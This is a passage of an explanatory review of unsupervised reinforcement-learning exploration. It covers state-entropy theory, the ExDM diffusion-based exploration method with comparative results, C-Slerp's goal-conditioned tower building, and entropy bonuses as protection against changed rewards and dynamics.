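The proof is geometric. Each policy's occupancy is a point, and the achievable occupancies fill a shape whose corners come from deterministic policies. The agent can reach the uniform distribution if this shape contains the centre of the space of all distributions. The more corners there are, the less likely they are to all lie on one side of the centre. With three states and two actions there are eight deterministic policies, and a sharper bound from the same proof gives at least a 53% probability that the agent can reach the uniform distribution. With three actions there are 27 policies, and the bound is 99.8%.

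The theorem assumes that the occupancies of deterministic policies are drawn independently and uniformly from all distributions, which is not true of real environments. In the corridor with rooms L, M and R, every policy spends about half its time in M. Adding actions that duplicate existing ones would create more deterministic policies but would never make the uniform distribution reachable.

The theorem also shows only that the policy must be random, and in a small environment a table of action probabilities can represent any random policy. The argument for more expressive models is stronger with continuous actions. Ying and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and moves to the state with that number. Its maximum-entropy policy is uniform over the interval, and a Gaussian policy cannot match it because a Gaussian has a single peak.

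ExDM trains a diffusion model to predict the noise added to states from the buffer. The agent's reward for a state is the model's average error in predicting that noise, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar states. This error is, up to weights and a constant, an upper bound on −log p(s), the usual reward for rarity. A high reward may therefore mean that a state is rare or only that the model fits it badly.

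Although the theorem motivates expressive policies, the agent explores with a Gaussian policy because sampling actions from a diffusion model takes many steps. The variety in the buffer comes from the succession of Gaussian policies. ExDM also trains a diffusion policy on this buffer, but when Ying and colleagues fine-tuned both, the diffusion policy did worse than the Gaussian one. They suggest that 100,000 fine-tuning steps may be too few for the diffusion policy.

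The table compares ExDM with earlier methods, with ten seeds each. Coverage is the share of small squares the agent visited in 100,000 steps in the largest of seven mazes. The adaptation score is the average over the middle half of 160 runs on URLB with a one-legged hopper added. A score of 1 matches an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

| Method | What it rewards in pre-training | Coverage of the largest maze | Adaptation score |
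| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExDM | error of a diffusion model | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CeSD | distinct skills in separate regions | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| CIC | skills, with a contrastive representation | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Random network distillation | prediction error | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| MEPOL | state entropy | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| RE3 | state entropy | 0.46 | 0.46 |

ExDM leads in both columns. The paper reports a coverage gain of up to 51%, which matches the comparison with CIC in this maze. The gain over MEPOL, the best earlier method there, is 20%. In the simpler mazes ExDM and MEPOL are almost equal, with 0.99 and 0.98 in one of them.

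Among the other methods, coverage poorly predicts adaptation. MEPOL has the second-highest coverage in the maze but adapts worse than random network distillation, which covers little more than half as much. The coverage and adaptation columns come from different environments, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the grid-world results of Joseph and colleagues suggest the same.

The paper's overall scores also leave out APT, an older entropy method that beat ExDM on all four walker tasks, with 504 points against 390 for running. But ExDM was far ahead on the four-legged robot, with 874 points against 582 for walking. ExDM's adaptation score rose as Ying and colleagues lengthened pre-training from 100,000 to 2 million steps.

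### Eight cubes and a billion steps

A task with a long sequence of necessary steps is a harder test than running or reaching. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained agents to build a tower of eight cubes in simulation. The agent applies forces directly to the cubes instead of using a gripper. Every cube must end up within 1 cm of its target height, and the tower within 4 cm of its target position. Two curiosity methods, random network distillation and ICM, found no successful state in one billion steps.

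Their own method, C-Slerp, learned to build the tower without a task reward, demonstrations or a sequence of easier goals. It trains a contrastive critic that represents each state as a point on a sphere, and learns a rotation that predicts where this point will be after a typical stretch of time. If each stretch turns the point by 20 degrees and the goal lies 80 degrees away, the plan has four stretches, with waypoints at 20, 40 and 60 degrees. The agent pursues the furthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable, and replans every ten steps.

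The number of waypoints has to fit the distance to the goal. When Park and colleagues fixed it in advance, the agent made little progress on the tower. This included the version with no waypoints, which aimed straight for the finished tower, so knowing the goal was not enough. On the gripper tasks, which go up to five cubes, C-Slerp was the only method to succeed every time the task was to build a tower. The five competing methods also knew the goal, but most never succeeded.

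The two curiosity methods reward prediction error, and Park and colleagues did not test an entropy maximiser, so their result doesn't show that entropy maximisation would fail. The arithmetic for eight cubes suggests that it would if it treated all arrangements alike. MEGA did learn to stack two cubes, but that is a much smaller problem.

C-Slerp also has the advantage of receiving the target arrangement in every episode and practising only for that kind of target. Its success is evidence that a known goal, combined with a plan of suitable length, can make a long task learnable, but not that the agent would be ready for a different task. An agent pre-trained for unknown tasks has no such target, so the useful question is which features of the cubes it should cover.

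### When the task changes and the agent cannot adapt

The worst-case argument lets the agent adapt to a new reward. Ashlag and colleagues study an agent that trains on one reward, plus a state-entropy bonus of weight α, and must then cope with a changed reward without further training. They prove that the bonus exactly solves a problem of this kind. For a policy with occupancy d, the lowest return over a certain set of changed rewards is

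return under the original reward + α(H(d) − log S) − ε

Here S is the number of states and ε sets the size of the changes. The loss in a state is the amount by which a change lowers the policy's reward there. The set contains every reward for which α times the logarithm of the average of exp(loss/α) over all states is at most ε.

With three rooms, α = 1 and ε = 0, an opponent can take reward away from one room only if it adds some elsewhere. A policy that stays in A can lose 1.10. If the policy spends 80% of its time in A and 10% in each of the other rooms, the most damaging change takes 0.88 from A and adds 1.20 to each of the others, which reduces the agent's average reward by 0.46. A policy that divides its time evenly loses nothing. State entropy therefore protects against rewards moving to places the agent rarely visits. A larger α protects against more concentrated changes, because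 it lets the opponent take more reward from a few states.

No such exact result is possible for changes in the environment's dynamics. If every state has the same reward, changing the transitions cannot affect the return, so a bonus that depends only on the policy and the original transitions would have to be zero. Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return when the dynamics change, and show that adding action entropy weakens the bound. They also prove that either kind of entropy bonus can reduce the average return in an agent's worst runs by any amount, because entropy does not favour routes with predictable results.

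One test of the theory used a grid where agents had learned to walk from one corner to the opposite corner. Each agent trained with the strongest bonus that lowered its normal performance by less than 5%, and the agents rewarded for state entropy also had some action entropy to keep training stable. Across 25 seeds, state entropy helped most when a large wall blocked part of the grid and when the goal moved, especially to a place far from the original. When small obstacles appeared all over the grid, action entropy alone was slightly better.

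The advantage of state entropy depended on how many runs the agent used to estimate it. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, agents that used only four runs per estimate were no longer clearly more robust than agents trained with action entropy alone. When the estimate comes from a single run, the agent can maximise it by taking the same long detour every time. It then visits many states but learns only one route. Its performance on the original task hardly changes, so the weakness shows up only when something blocks that route.
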